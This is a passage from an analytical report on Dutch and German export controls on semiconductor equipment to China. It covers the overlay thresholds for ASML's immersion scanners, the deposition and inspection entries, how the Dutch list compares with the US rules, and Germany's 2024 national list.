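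The central claims rest on two anonymous sources, and neither the Chinese authorities nor Huawei, which helps coordinate the project, commented. The report contains no measurements of the light source's power, the finest line the machine can print or how accurately it aligns one layer with the next. It is fair evidence that China can produce EUV light inside a very large test machine. ASML took most of two decades to go from there to printing chips reliably and at a reasonable cost. China may do it faster. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer now at the research firm SemiAnalysis, pointed out that commercial EUV already exists, so the Chinese engineers "aren't starting from zero".

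*China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, showed a prototype EUV light source with an output of 15 watts in October 2026. ASML's production scanners use sources of 250 watts or more. The start-up claims that 90% of the components are Chinese and hopes to bring the source to market in three to five years. Even if it succeeds, China would still need the mirrors and the rest of the scanner.

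In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, Jo (2026) reports that experts doubt China can develop a viable EUV scanner within the next decade. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, said that China announced its own 193 nm scanner a few years ago, but that he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production. He suspects that such announcements are partly meant to convince the United States and its allies that their restrictions are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University said that state-backed projects are also under pressure to show results.

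Such long forecasts deserve some caution. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in April 2025 that China would need "many, many years" to develop EUV technology, although the Shenzhen prototype was apparently already running by then. Industry experts told The Economist in July 2026 that China was moving faster than they had expected, though most still thought a fully working machine could be a decade away. Until China has one, it will have to keep making its most advanced chips on immersion scanners.

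## Immersion deep ultraviolet machines and the overlay threshold

Until September 2023, ASML could sell immersion scanners to Chinese fabs without a Dutch export licence. The Dutch government has since extended export controls to them in two stages, starting with the most precise models. The rules set three technical conditions, and a scanner that meets all three needs a licence to leave the EU. They contain neither the word "immersion" nor the name of any ASML machine.

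### The legal test

The September 2024 version of the Dutch regulation, printed in the Staatscourant, sets these conditions:

1. The light source has a wavelength of 193 nm or more.
2. The scanner can print features of 45 nm or smaller.
3. The scanner's overlay (DCO) falls within a stated range. One entry covers scanners with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less, and another covers those above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm.

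The regulation also fixes the formula for the second condition. It calls the result the minimum resolvable feature size, or MRF:

MRF = K × λ / NA, with K = 0.25

This is the Rayleigh criterion with k₁ set at its physical limit. An immersion scanner with a numerical aperture of 1.35 gives:

0.25 × 193 nm / 1.35 = 35.7 nm

That is below 45 nm, so the machine meets the condition. A good dry scanner can use the same light, but its lens has an aperture of about 0.93:

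0.25 × 193 nm / 0.93 = 51.9 nm

The dry scanner therefore needs no licence under these entries, however good its overlay. A better lens would not change that, because reaching 45 nm at this wavelength requires a numerical aperture of at least 1.07, and the aperture cannot exceed 1 with air under the lens. The 45 nm limit thus separates immersion machines from dry ones, although it does not refer to water.

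With K at 0.35, the same immersion scanner would come out at 50 nm and fall outside the control. In a real fab, k₁ varies with the process, so an exporter and a licensing officer could disagree about its value. The fixed value avoids that dispute by assuming that every scanner achieves the finest single exposure physics allows. The formula ignores multiple patterning, with which even a dry scanner can get below 45 nm.

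Newer immersion scanners can be distinguished from older ones by overlay, which has improved from one generation to the next, but not by resolution, because ASML's recent models share the same wavelength and aperture. The regulation does not prescribe a method for testing overlay. ASML applies the rule by model, which suggests that whether a machine is controlled depends on its model's rated overlay rather than on a measurement of the individual machine.

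### Two overlay bands

| Type of scanner | Overlay (DCO) | ASML models | Dutch licence required since | Control list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion | 1.50 nm or less | NXT:2000i and later | 1 September 2023 | EU list, entry 3B501.f.1.b |
| Immersion | Above 1.50 nm, up to 2.40 nm | NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | 7 September 2024 | Dutch list, entry 3B801.f.6 |
| Immersion | Above 2.40 nm | None in ASML's 2024 range | Not required | None |
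| Dry DUV | Any | ASML's dry scanners | Not required | None |

The NXT:1980i was at the lower end of ASML's immersion range in 2024, according to Wccftech's *ASML Will Now Require Dutch License To Ship Older Chip Machines*, so the two bands together cover every immersion scanner the company was then selling. An old second-hand machine with an overlay worse than 2.40 nm would fall outside both, but the authorities could still stop its export under the catch-all.

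Germany has controlled the 1.50 nm band since November 2025, when the band moved to the EU list. A chipmaker in Dresden that wants to sell a used NXT:2000i to a Chinese buyer now needs a licence from BAFA. It needs a licence for a used NXT:1980i only if BAFA intervenes, for example under Article 10, because the 2.40 nm band stayed on the Dutch list (Staatscourant, *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken*, 2025). The EU list changed again on 20 November 2026. AEB's summary of the new chipmaking entries mentions EUV lithography but not immersion scanners, so the 2.40 nm band is probably still on the Dutch list alone, although the summary gives only examples.

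The Dutch government expected this gap. When it announced its first controls in March 2023, it told parliament that few countries had such equipment, so most member states had no immediate reason to copy the Dutch rule. It added that no government had yet used Article 10.

### The understanding of January 2023

The United States initially acted alone when it restricted exports of advanced chipmaking tools to China in October 2022. American companies do not make immersion scanners, and Dutch and Japanese toolmakers could have replaced much of what American firms were barred from selling. CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls* explains that the policy therefore depended on the Dutch and Japanese governments joining. The three countries reportedly reached a deal in January 2023.

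None of the governments announced the deal's terms. At the end of February, Mayer Brown (2023) noted that Japan's economy ministry had made no official statement about possible measures. The best evidence for a deal is that the Dutch and Japanese governments both announced controls on advanced chipmaking tools in March. Neither mentioned China as the target or an agreement with Washington. CSIS thinks they kept quiet to reduce the risk of Chinese retaliation.

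The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, came close to confirming an understanding between the three governments. In her letter to parliament of 8 March, the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023), she wrote that talks with "international partners", whom she did not name, had also shown the need for extra national controls. It is reasonable to conclude that there was an understanding, but without a public text outsiders cannot check what each side promised. This makes later disputes harder to settle if the United States complains that the Dutch controls are too narrow and the Netherlands replies that nobody agreed to more.

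Japan's controls took effect in July 2023 and covered 23 types of equipment, including scanners that use argon fluoride lasers, which produce 193 nm light, or more advanced light sources. This mattered to the Dutch because Nikon also makes immersion scanners and could have taken orders that ASML had to refuse. Like the Dutch rule, the Japanese one applies to all destinations.

### The first Dutch rule

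Schreinemacher's letter gave three aims for controlling chipmaking technology: keeping Dutch goods out of unwanted uses such as weapons, avoiding unwanted long-term strategic dependencies, and preserving Dutch technological leadership. Officials weigh each licence application against all three, so they can have doubts about a sale even if the Chinese buyer makes only civilian chips.

The last two aims are harder to justify under Article 9 of the EU Regulation, which allows national controls only for public security or human rights. CSIS reads the letter as treating dependency and leadership as matters of public security. The explanatory notes to the Dutch regulation make a more cautious case, based mainly on advanced military uses of the chips. They add that uncontrolled exports could affect the security of the Netherlands and its allies in other ways in the long run (Staatscourant, 2023).

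The letter promised controls on the "most advanced" immersion scanners but did not define them, so ASML had to guess which models were covered. In its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023), issued the same day, ASML took the phrase to mean the NXT:2000i and later models, which it had already described to investors as "critical immersion". It also told investors that customers making mainly older kinds of chips were well served by its less advanced immersion scanners.

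The regulation published on 30 June set an overlay limit of 1.50 nm, which covered the NXT:2000i and its successors, as ASML had predicted. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023) confirmed that the government did not control the company's other DUV systems. The rule came into force on 1 September, and ASML expected it to have no material effect on its finances.

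Schreinemacher called the choice of equipment "surgical". She wanted to avoid disrupting supplies for ordinary chips and to take account of foreign competition. In late March 2023, the opposition MP Eppink asked her what else the government could do, such as also restricting more common technology. In their written exchange, *Vragen van het lid Eppink* (2023), she answered on 11 April that the government would consider it if such exports turned out to harm security. Her successor introduced such restrictions 17 months later.

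### Licences withdrawn at the turn of 2024

The new rule did not stop sales immediately. ASML still held a licence to ship its NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i scanners in 2023, but it warned Chinese customers not to expect deliveries of its most advanced immersion models from 2024 onward, according to XM's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*.

On 1 January 2024, ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) disclosed that the government had recently revoked part of the licence, affecting a small number of customers in China. ASML gave no reason. Nothing in the statement suggests that the company had supplied false information or broken a condition, so foreign and security policy is the most likely ground.

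Later that month, ASML's executives told investors that they did not expect to get licences to ship the NXT:2000i or anything newer to China in 2024. Mint's *US-China tech war* reports their estimate that the restrictions would reduce ASML's equipment sales in China by 10% to 15%. The government had let some of these machines go to Chinese customers in 2023 under the same regulation, so ASML was forecasting stricter decisions by the ministry, and it had good reason to forecast them accurately.

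### How two older models came back under Dutch licensing

The 1.50 nm limit did not cover the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. The United States considered this limit too generous. In October 2023 it began to restrict shipments of these models to China under its own rules, in which it claims authority over some machines made abroad. The Dutch company ASML then had to apply to Washington for licences to ship them from the Netherlands, although the Dutch government did not require such licences.

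Reinette Klever, who succeeded Schreinemacher as trade minister, added the 2.40 nm band to the Dutch list on 6 September 2024, and it took effect the next day. The American rule does not apply when the exporting country controls the machine itself. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) therefore announced that the company would apply to the Dutch government instead of the American government for licenses to export these two models. ASML called it a "technical change" with no effect on its financial outlook.

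Klever gave a different reason in the Dutch government's *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024): "I've made this decision for reasons of security." She also cited technological advances and the geopolitical situation. According to the explanatory notes, machines in the 2.40 nm band can also help to make advanced chips with military uses. This was already true a year earlier, when the government left them out of the controls. The timing suggests that the government also wanted to regain authority over ASML's exports, though the law required it to justify the controls on security grounds.

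The change widened the licence requirement. The Dutch rule applies to every customer outside the EU, whereas the American rule, according to ASML, applied only to a limited number of advanced fabs. ASML could sell an NXT:1980i to a Chinese maker of simple chips without a licence in August 2024, but needed a Dutch one from September. Because the two models were now listed, ASML also needed a licence to supply spare parts and software updates for those already in China, according to AJOT's *ASML needs licence to service some equipment in China, Dutch government says*.

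The ministry expected nine licence applications for this band at first and five a year after that, on top of the 20 a year it had forecast for equipment already listed. ASML shipped 131 immersion scanners in 2025. If the forecasts were roughly right, many licences must cover several machines.

### Making 7 nm-class chips without EUV

Immersion scanners can make chips of the 7 nm generation. TSMC did this first, in 2018, before EUV was ready for mass production, and SMIC did it later. In late August 2023, days before the Dutch rule took effect, Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro phone. The Canadian chip-analysis firm TechInsights took the phone apart and identified its processor as a 7 nm-class chip made by SMIC.

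The tightest wiring on chips of this generation repeats about every 40 nm. The fins, thin ridges of silicon that form the transistors, repeat about every 30 nm. An immersion scanner can print lines that repeat every 76 nm in one exposure, so the fab has to divide or multiply the pattern:

| Spacing from one line to the next | What an immersion scanner needs | Example on a 7 nm-class chip |
|---|---|---|
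| 76 nm or more | One exposure | Upper wiring layers |
| 38 to 76 nm | Two masks, or one exposure and one doubling with a deposited film | Tightest wiring, about 40 nm |
| 19 to 38 nm | One exposure and two doublings | Fins, about 30 nm |

An immersion scanner may need three or four exposures, including those that cut the lines to length, to print a wiring layer that an EUV scanner could print in one.

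A scanner that has to expose a layer four times can process only about a quarter as many wafers for that layer. To make the same number of chips, a fab without EUV has to buy more immersion scanners and more of the etching and deposition tools used between exposures. Export controls on immersion scanners can therefore limit how many advanced chips China makes, even if they cannot stop production entirely.

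Multiple patterning also lowers yield. If it adds 30 passes and each one ruins 1% of the chips, about 74% survive those passes (0.99³⁰). If each pass ruins 2%, only about 55% survive. These loss rates are hypothetical, but they show how a small improvement in each step compounds.

Better overlay is one such improvement. In the tightest wiring, lines and the gaps between them are each about 20 nm wide. If the fab aligns two masks separately to the layer below, their random errors combine, and the typical error between the two patterns is about 1.4 times the error of each. That is about 2.1 nm, or a tenth of the gap, for a scanner at the 1.50 nm limit, and about 3.4 nm, or a sixth of the gap, for one at 2.40 nm. The 2.40 nm scanner can still make this wiring, but it leaves less room for other errors in the process.

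Large chips lose the most yield because each one covers more of the wafer and is more likely to contain a defect. In a simple model with randomly scattered defects, a process that yields 70% for a phone processor yields only about 12% (0.7⁶) for a chip six times the size, which is about as large as many AI processors. Designers can reduce the loss by building in spare circuits and switching off faulty ones, so the real yield would be higher. SMIC does not publish its yields for these chips, and outside estimates differ widely.

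A low yield would ruin most commercial chipmakers. It is less of an obstacle for SMIC, because American rules cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020 and the Chinese government is willing to pay for a domestic supply. Low yield still matters, because faulty chips use up scanner time that China cannot easily replace.

The 1.50 nm threshold does not separate scanners that can make 7 nm-class chips from scanners that cannot. As Wccftech points out, ASML's product brief for the NXT:1980Di, a version of the NXT:1980i, describes a scanner that "addresses multiple patterning requirements" and is cost-effective for "advanced nodes". ASML also told investors that its less advanced immersion scanners served makers of mature chips well. Both statements are true, and these machines cause governments so much trouble because a fab can use an NXT:1980i for car chips one year and AI processors the next.

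### What ASML may still sell, and to whom

Under these rules, ASML can sell dry scanners to China without a licence. It must apply for a licence to sell immersion scanners, and whether it gets one depends on the model and the buyer. Chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea can get even the newest models. Chinese buyers can apparently no longer get the NXT:2000i or later models, although no published rule bars these sales.

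Sales of the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i to China are harder to judge from outside because the ministry does not announce a policy for them. ASML certainly still sells some DUV machines there. China accounted for 23% of ASML's €8.4 billion in system sales in the third quarter of 2026, or about €1.9 billion, according to *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle* (Bakolia, 2026). That figure includes dry scanners, so it cannot be used to determine how many immersion machines the ministry approved.

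IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. If so, even a complete halt to sales would take time to affect their output.

The MATCH Act would replace the Dutch government's case-by-case review of applications with something much closer to a ban. Sjoerdsma (2026), in *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma*, told parliament in May that the bill aims for countrywide controls with a "presumption of denial", meaning that officials would refuse an application unless the applicant could persuade them otherwise.

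For the NXT:2000i and later models, this difference has had little practical effect on China since 2024, because both approaches lead to a refusal. It matters for the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, which the Dutch government can approve for a fab that makes ordinary chips and refuse for one suspected of making advanced processors. A countrywide rule would normally block both sales.

In 2023 the opposition MP Eppink asked Schreinemacher whether judging each case separately would create grey areas through which Dutch technology could reach the wrong places, and whether a clear line would be better. She replied that the risk differs from one transaction to the next, even within the same country. She added that a buyer cannot simply move such a scanner, because it is large and complex, the new site has to meet technical requirements, and Dutch staff have to help set it up, which requires separate export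 licences.

Her answer deals fairly well with a scanner that changes hands, but not with a fab that keeps its scanner in place and starts printing different chips on it, which needs no new building and perhaps no Dutch engineer. The ministry can attach conditions about use to a licence, but then it has to find out whether the fab obeys them. A countrywide ban avoids that problem but also cuts off fabs that pose little risk. Sjoerdsma considers such a ban excessive. On 26 November 2026 he told MPs that the bill's restrictions go "far, far too far" and could leave ASML unable to do any business in China (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

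## Deposition, cleaning, inspection and software on the Dutch list

A fab with immersion scanners needs other tools to turn several exposures into a working chip. The Netherlands also requires export licences for certain machines that deposit films, clean wafers or inspect the result, and for software that helps design masks. The list names no companies, but its deposition entries mainly affect ASM International (ASM), while ASML sells inspection machines, overlay-measuring machines and mask software.

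### Building the transistor

The newest transistors, called gate-all-around, carry current through a stack of thin silicon sheets. The gate, which switches the current on and off, wraps around each sheet. To make the stack, a fab grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium by epitaxy, a kind of deposition in which each new layer continues the crystal structure of the layer beneath it. The fab later etches away the silicon-germanium, leaving silicon sheets with narrow gaps between them.

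The epitaxy entry covers machines with one chamber that cleans the wafer's surface and another designed to grow layers at 685 °C or lower. Cleaning removes oxide that would disturb the crystal, and the low temperature limits how much germanium spreads into the silicon and blurs the boundary between layers.

The fab then has to coat the inside of the gaps, often by atomic layer deposition (ALD). The machine lets in a gas that sticks to every exposed surface in a single layer, pumps out the rest, and lets in a second gas that reacts with that layer. Each cycle adds a thin film of even thickness to every exposed surface, including the underside of a sheet.

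One such film is a work-function metal, which sets the voltage at which the transistor switches on. The entry covers ALD machines that can deposit titanium aluminium carbide with a work function (the energy needed to pull an electron out of the metal) above 4.0 electronvolts. It applies only to machines with more than one metal source, including one for aluminium, and a heated vessel for the precursor, the chemical that supplies the metal. In the version published in the Staatscourant in June 2023, the vessel had to be designed for more than 45 °C. The version published there in September 2024 lowered the threshold to 30 °C, which widened the control.

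Both entries moved to the EU list in November 2025.

### Wiring the chip

Metal lines above the transistors carry the signals. Neighbouring lines store some charge across the insulator between them, which slows the signals. The stored charge increases with the insulator's dielectric constant, k. Silicon dioxide has a k of about 3.9, so replacing it with an insulator with a k of 3.0 reduces the stored charge by almost a quarter.

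The EU list now includes one entry for low-k films, covering gaps narrower than 25 nm and a k below 3.3. Three others are still on the Dutch national list. The strictest covers machines that deposit a film with a k below 3.0 in gaps narrower than 24 nm and cure it with ultraviolet light on the same platform. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes the American export rules, explains in the Federal Register (2024) that using a single platform keeps moisture away from the film between the two steps. The other two cover silicon-carbon films in deep gaps, one with a k below 4.4 and gaps under 35 nm, the other with a k below 5.3 and gaps under 70 nm.

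Copper lines need a barrier layer to stop copper atoms from leaking into the insulator. In a line 12 nm wide, a barrier 2 nm thick on each side would take up a third of the width. Molybdenum and ruthenium can be used with a thinner barrier or none. The list covers ALD machines for either metal if the precursor source is designed for more than 75 °C and the chamber can use a hydrogen-containing gas at 30 torr or more, about 4% of atmospheric pressure. The source need not be part of the machine, because some fabs keep toxic chemicals on a separate floor. This entry has had an EU counterpart since 20 November 2026. Another national entry covers machines that grow tungsten or molybdenum only in the intended places, without a barrier.

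Before the metal goes in, the fab has to clean the hole, because residue at the bottom raises the electrical resistance. Two entries cover this step. One is for machines that remove polymer residue and copper oxide in a vacuum before copper deposition. The other is for machines with several chambers or stations that remove oxide or dirt without liquid.

### Why the list mentions holes 200 times as deep as they are wide

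These holes are for capacitors in dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the working memory of computers and AI processors. Each DRAM cell stores one bit as a charge on a capacitor, and how much charge it can hold at a given voltage depends on its capacitance:

C = k × ε₀ × A / d

A is the area of the capacitor's plates, d is the thickness of the insulator between them, and ε₀ is a physical constant. A smaller cell leaves less floor space for the capacitor, but the chip still needs enough charge to read the bit reliably. Designers cannot make the insulator much thinner, because the charge would leak away, so they make the capacitor taller and choose an insulator with a higher k.

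A round hole 20 nm wide and 4,000 nm deep has a wall with 800 times the area of its floor. A drinking straw 6 mm wide with the same proportions would be 1.2 m long. The machine has to coat the inside of the hole evenly, because a film that grew faster near the opening would close the hole before the gas reached the bottom.

The entry covers machines that can do this in a single chamber with an insulator whose k is above 40, about ten times that of silicon dioxide. They must also use direct liquid injection, which turns liquid precursors into vapour inside the equipment. BIS explains that some of the metal compounds evaporate poorly and would otherwise supply too little vapour for such a large surface.

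According to BIS, ratios above 200:1 are characteristic of 3D DRAM, a design that stacks memory cells. The threshold therefore applies to machines for a coming generation of memory. Stacking adds capacity without finer printing, so it could be especially useful to a country that cannot buy EUV scanners. A second Dutch entry, for ratios of at least 50:1 and a k above 35, covers machines for the advanced DRAM that manufacturers already make.

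### Inspection, overlay and mask software

Inspection machines search a patterned wafer for defects. The Dutch entry covers those that handle wafers of 300 mm or more and can find defects of 21 nm or smaller. They must also have at least one of these features:

- a light source with a wavelength below 400 nm
- an electron beam with a resolution of 1.65 nm or better
- a cold field emission source, which produces a very narrow electron beam
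- two or more electron-beam sources

A fab that finds a defect early can correct the process before it ruins more wafers, which is especially valuable with multiple patterning.

Overlay-measuring machines check how accurately one pattern has landed on another. The list covers machines accurate to 0.5 nm or better that either fit into a track (the machine that coats and develops the resist) or can switch wavelength and take a measurement within 25 milliseconds. Both features let a fab measure more wafers without slowing production. Multiple patterning depends on good overlay, so a fab that cannot buy a better immersion scanner can still gain from measuring overlay more precisely.

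Computational lithography software predicts how light will blur a pattern and changes the shapes on the mask to compensate. It can also help divide one layer among several masks. BIS had controlled such software only for EUV, but added DUV software because better masks can bring the smallest printable feature below 40 nm.

The Dutch entry for DUV mask software has no performance threshold, so it covers software for any DUV mask, including one for a simple chip with large features.

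### What changed on 1 April 2025

The first Dutch list, from 2023, had entries for scanners and pellicles but only three for deposition, which covered epitaxy, work-function metals and one low-k film. The April 2025 expansion added twelve entries outside lithography: seven for deposition, two for cleaning, two for inspection and measurement, and one for mask software. It also covered some products that increase a scanner's output.

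Reinette Klever, then trade minister, defended the change in a Dutch government statement, citing "increased security risks associated with the uncontrolled export" of the equipment. She argued that buyers could combine it with technology from other countries to make advanced chips for military use.

Her argument about combining tools is sound, since no fab makes chips with Dutch equipment alone. But it applied just as well in 2023, and the explanatory notes in the Staatscourant mention only "the latest technological insights", not what had changed. A ministry spokesperson played down the change, telling Meijer and Sterling (*Netherlands to expand export controls on semiconductor equipment*) that minor changes due to technical developments would happen occasionally.

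The timing suggests that new American controls were another reason. The United States announced a large package of them on 2 December 2024. A day later, the Dutch trade journalist van Gerven (2024), in *ASM, ASML and Nexperia not impacted by new US semicon export crackdown*, reported that ASM and ASML were exempt but that this could change if the Dutch government adopted the same rules. Klever signed her expansion on 13 January, six weeks after the American announcement.

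### How closely the Dutch text follows the American one

All twelve additions have a counterpart in the American rule, usually with the same numbers. Seven of the American entries were new in December 2024, and the United States already controlled the equipment in the other five. For tools that it considers specific to advanced chips, BIS requires a licence for all of China and normally refuses it. It is less strict with tools that also have legitimate uses in making ordinary chips.

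| Tool | Dutch or new EU code | American code | American treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epitaxy | EU 3B501.a.4 | 3B001.a.4 | Stricter |
| ALD of work-function metals | EU 3B501.n.1.c | 3B001.d.8 | Stricter |
| Low-k film in gaps under 25 nm | EU 3B501.n.5 | 3B001.d.15 | Stricter |
| ALD of molybdenum or ruthenium | 3B801.d.3 | 3B001.d.18 | Stricter |
| Low-k film cured with ultraviolet light | 3B801.d.4 | 3B001.d.17 | Stricter |
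| Capacitor films, 200:1 | 3B801.d.5 | 3B001.d.19 | Stricter |
| Capacitor films, 50:1 | 3B801.d.6 | 3B993.d.4 | Less strict |
| Tungsten or molybdenum without a barrier | 3B801.d.7 | 3B001.d.12 | Stricter |
| Silicon-carbon films, gaps under 35 nm | 3B801.d.8 | 3B001.d.14 | Stricter |
| Silicon-carbon films, gaps under 70 nm | 3B801.d.9 | 3B993.d.1 | Less strict |
| Dry cleaning | 3B801.c.1 and c.2 | 3B993.p.1 and p.3 | Less strict |
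| Defect inspection | 3B802.c.1 | 3B993.q.1 | Less strict |
| Overlay measurement | 3B802.c.2 | 3B993.q.2.b | Less strict |
| DUV mask software | 3D809 | 3D993.c | Less strict |

The Dutch rule makes no such distinction between the tools, but its software entries divide them the same way. Entry 3D807 covers software for deposition tools in the stricter American group, and 3D808 covers software for deposition and cleaning tools in the less strict group. Like BIS, the Dutch government revised its epitaxy entry by dropping a condition about the atmosphere inside the machine, removing the mention of carbon-doped silicon and converting the temperature to kelvin.

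The Dutch entries repeat what looks like an American drafting error. BIS explains that the capacitor films require two metal precursors, but its rule covers machines that inject "more than two". Read literally, neither country's entries cover a machine that injects exactly two.

This is strong evidence that Dutch officials worked from the American text or a shared draft. A shared draft is plausible for at least some of the text, because the Netherlands published its first epitaxy entry in June 2023, four months before the United States did.

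The Dutch and American rules still differ in places. The Dutch entries for dry cleaning and barrier-free metal cover only machines with several chambers or stations, a condition the American entries lack. The Dutch entry for ultraviolet-cured films is broader because it applies to gaps narrower than 24 nm, whereas the American limit of 24 nm applies to a line and a gap together. The Dutch list also has no entry for the software or technology behind inspection and overlay machines, but BIS controls software and technology for developing and producing them.

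The larger difference is in which destinations require a licence. The Dutch rule covers all destinations outside the EU, while the American rule for the stricter group covers China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The American rule is still harsher for a Chinese buyer, because a Dutch minister can approve the sale of a capacitor-film machine that BIS would normally refuse.

### American entries missing from the Dutch list

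BIS also controls machines that implant ions, heat a wafer above 1,000 °C for less than two milliseconds, measure a wafer's shape before exposure, or etch the deep holes that connect stacked memory chips. The Dutch national list covers none of these. No large Dutch company makes implanters or etching machines, so a Dutch control would affect few exports. The EU list fills part of the gap by controlling certain dry-etching tools and, since 20 November 2026, machines that clean wafers one at a time.

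The Dutch national list also omits two processes on the American list that are closer to Dutch industry: ALD of tungsten, and the growth of certain silicon-carbon films in furnaces that hold a stack of wafers. An exporter would still have to check the EU list. ASM is a leading ALD company and also sells furnaces of this general type. The Dutch government therefore seems to have chosen from the American list rather than copied every entry that might affect a Dutch company.

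### How many licences the government expected

The ministry's 2023 forecast of about 20 applications a year covered scanners, deposition tools and pellicles together, so how many of those were for ASM's tools is unknown. It estimated the total yearly cost to companies at €20,000 to €54,000, or about €1,000 to €2,700 per application.

The notes of January 2025 give no number for the new tools. They mention only a "very limited number" of exporters and a smaller administrative burden than earlier amendments caused. This suggests few applications, despite the many new entries.

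The government has been reluctant to give actual figures. When an MP asked whether it had approved a few, dozens or more than a hundred exports of ASML's restricted scanners to China, it replied that no licences had been needed before September 2023 (Tweede Kamer, 2024). For the period after that, it referred to its own forecast.

### What the controls cost ASM

Two days after the United States announced its package, ASM (2024) called the rules "largely in line" with its assumptions and kept its 2025 revenue target of €3.2 billion to €3.6 billion. It had already planned for lower sales in China. According to XM's *ASM International reaffirms outlook despite new US export restrictions*, the company also warned of an indirect effect, because the controls covered kinds of equipment that it does not make. A Chinese fab that cannot get an American etching machine, for example, may have no use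 for the ASM machine meant to work alongside it.

In February 2025, ASM (2025) again forecast a fall in revenue from China, citing the new American controls. It still expected a substantial increase in sales of equipment for gate-all-around chips, which much of its controlled equipment helps to make. The main makers of these chips are outside China, so ASM can grow despite losing Chinese orders, as long as the Dutch government keeps approving its exports to Taiwan and South Korea.

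## Germany: components, national controls and the absence of a formal deal

Germany has widened its export controls on chip technology since 2024 but has no publicly known agreement with the United States on chipmaking equipment. The national list it adopted in 2024 does not mention lithography scanners, Zeiss's optics or Trumpf's lasers. The EU dual-use list covers some of these products but not others.

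The Dutch understanding with Washington is unpublished too, but the Dutch government followed it with controls on immersion scanners. In mid-2024, Germann and colleagues wrote that American talks with Germany had not yet led to a formal deal. The United States also needs a German deal less, because finished scanners, including their German parts, leave the EU under Dutch licences.

### The national list of July 2024

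Chancellor Olaf Scholz and his economy minister, Robert Habeck, signed an ordinance on 17 July 2024 that added new items to Germany's Export List. The federal law gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt (2024), published it on 22 July, and it took effect the next day. Scholz sent it to parliament more than five weeks later, on 30 August, and the upper house did not have to approve it. The German government can therefore impose controls on another chipmaking tool about as quickly as the Dutch minister can.

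The federal government printed the ordinance together with its reasons in the Bundesregierung's *Einundzwanzigste Verordnung zur Änderung der Außenwirtschaftsverordnung* (2024). It added eight groups of items, several of them for quantum computers. These are the main entries that concern chips:

| Item | German code | What the entry covers |
|---|---|---|
| Dry-etching machines | 3B1901k | Machines that etch silicon-germanium at least 100 times as fast as silicon, and certain machines for directional etching |
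| Scanning electron microscopes | 3B1903 | Microscopes for imaging chips, with a stage accurate to better than 30 nm, images of more than 200 million pixels and several other features |
| Cold wafer testers | 3B1904 | Machines that test wafers of 100 mm or more at −268.65 °C or below |
| Cold-running chips | 3A1901a15 | Chips designed to work at −268.65 °C or below |
| Gate-all-around know-how | 3E1905 | Technology for developing or producing chips with these transistors |
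| Layout-recovery software | 3D1907 | Software that reconstructs a chip's design from microscope images of its layers |

The first etching test concerns gate-all-around transistors, which ASM's deposition machines also help to make. To make these transistors, the fab has to remove the silicon-germanium between the silicon sheets without damaging them. At a ratio of 100 to 1, a machine that removes 20 nm of silicon-germanium removes only 0.2 nm of silicon. Directional machines fall under the control only if they have three features: a pulsed radio-frequency power source, gas valves that switch in less than 300 milliseconds, and a wafer holder with at least 20 separately controlled temperature elements.

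Together, the microscopes and the software allow someone to photograph a finished chip layer by layer and work out its circuit, so controlling their export makes chips harder to copy. The cold testers and cold-running chips are useful for quantum computers, many of which work close to absolute zero.

The entry for gate-all-around know-how includes process recipes, which are the conditions and settings for a single production step. It expressly excludes maintenance and qualifying a tool for production. A German engineer therefore does not need a licence under this entry to repair a machine in a Chinese fab, even if the fab is trying to make gate-all-around chips.

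Most of these entries exempt exports to close partners covered by the EU001 general licence, such as the United States and Japan. The Dutch list of chipmaking tools has no such exemption.

In its explanation of the controls, the German government cites the military uses of quantum computing and artificial intelligence and relies on Article 9 of the EU Regulation. It does not mention China or an American request. It promises to seek to have the items listed internationally through the Wassenaar Arrangement, so that foreign competitors would face the same rules. Russia can block additions there, and Germany got a common rule only for the EU, in November 2025.

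The government expected a mid-double-digit number of applications each year. It estimated that each would take the exporter about three and a half hours and BAFA about one and a half working days. If the forecast means around 50 applications, processing them would take one BAFA official about a third of the year.

Three months later, the Dutch government put the same kinds of etching machines, microscopes and wafer testers on its own second list, under nearly the same numbers. The German government says that several EU countries had agreed on a common numbering system for their national lists. So the two governments probably worked from a shared list of items, although only the Dutch list covered EUV masks.

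### Which German parts need a German licence

The EU list now has entries for the etching machines, microscopes and testers. More important for Zeiss is the EU entry for the most precise immersion scanners. It probably extends to specially designed components, as the older entry for EUV scanners does. For a part that a company ships straight from Germany to China, the position is then as follows:

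| Part | German licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Specially designed for EUV scanners | Yes | On the EU list |
| Specially designed for the NXT:2000i and later immersion models | Probably, since November 2025 | On the EU list, if the entry extends to components |
| For the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | Not automatically | These scanners are only on the Dutch list |
| For dry DUV scanners | Not automatically | These scanners are on neither list |

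A mirror or laser in one of the last two rows may still need a licence under another entry, because the EU list has a category for sensors and lasers.

The third row shows a gap in the controls. If a fab in Shanghai needs a replacement lens module for an NXT:1980i, ASML needs a Dutch licence to send it from Veldhoven. A company sending the same module from Germany needs a German licence only if BAFA requires one, for example under Article 10. The German government could close the gap with another ordinance like the one of July 2024.

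Zeiss also sells its own products to chipmakers. Germann and colleagues list it among the few companies whose tools China relies on to inspect wafers and masks. The EU update of 20 November 2026 covers equipment for inspecting EUV masks, so it may affect Zeiss more directly than the rules on scanners do.

### What Washington asked for

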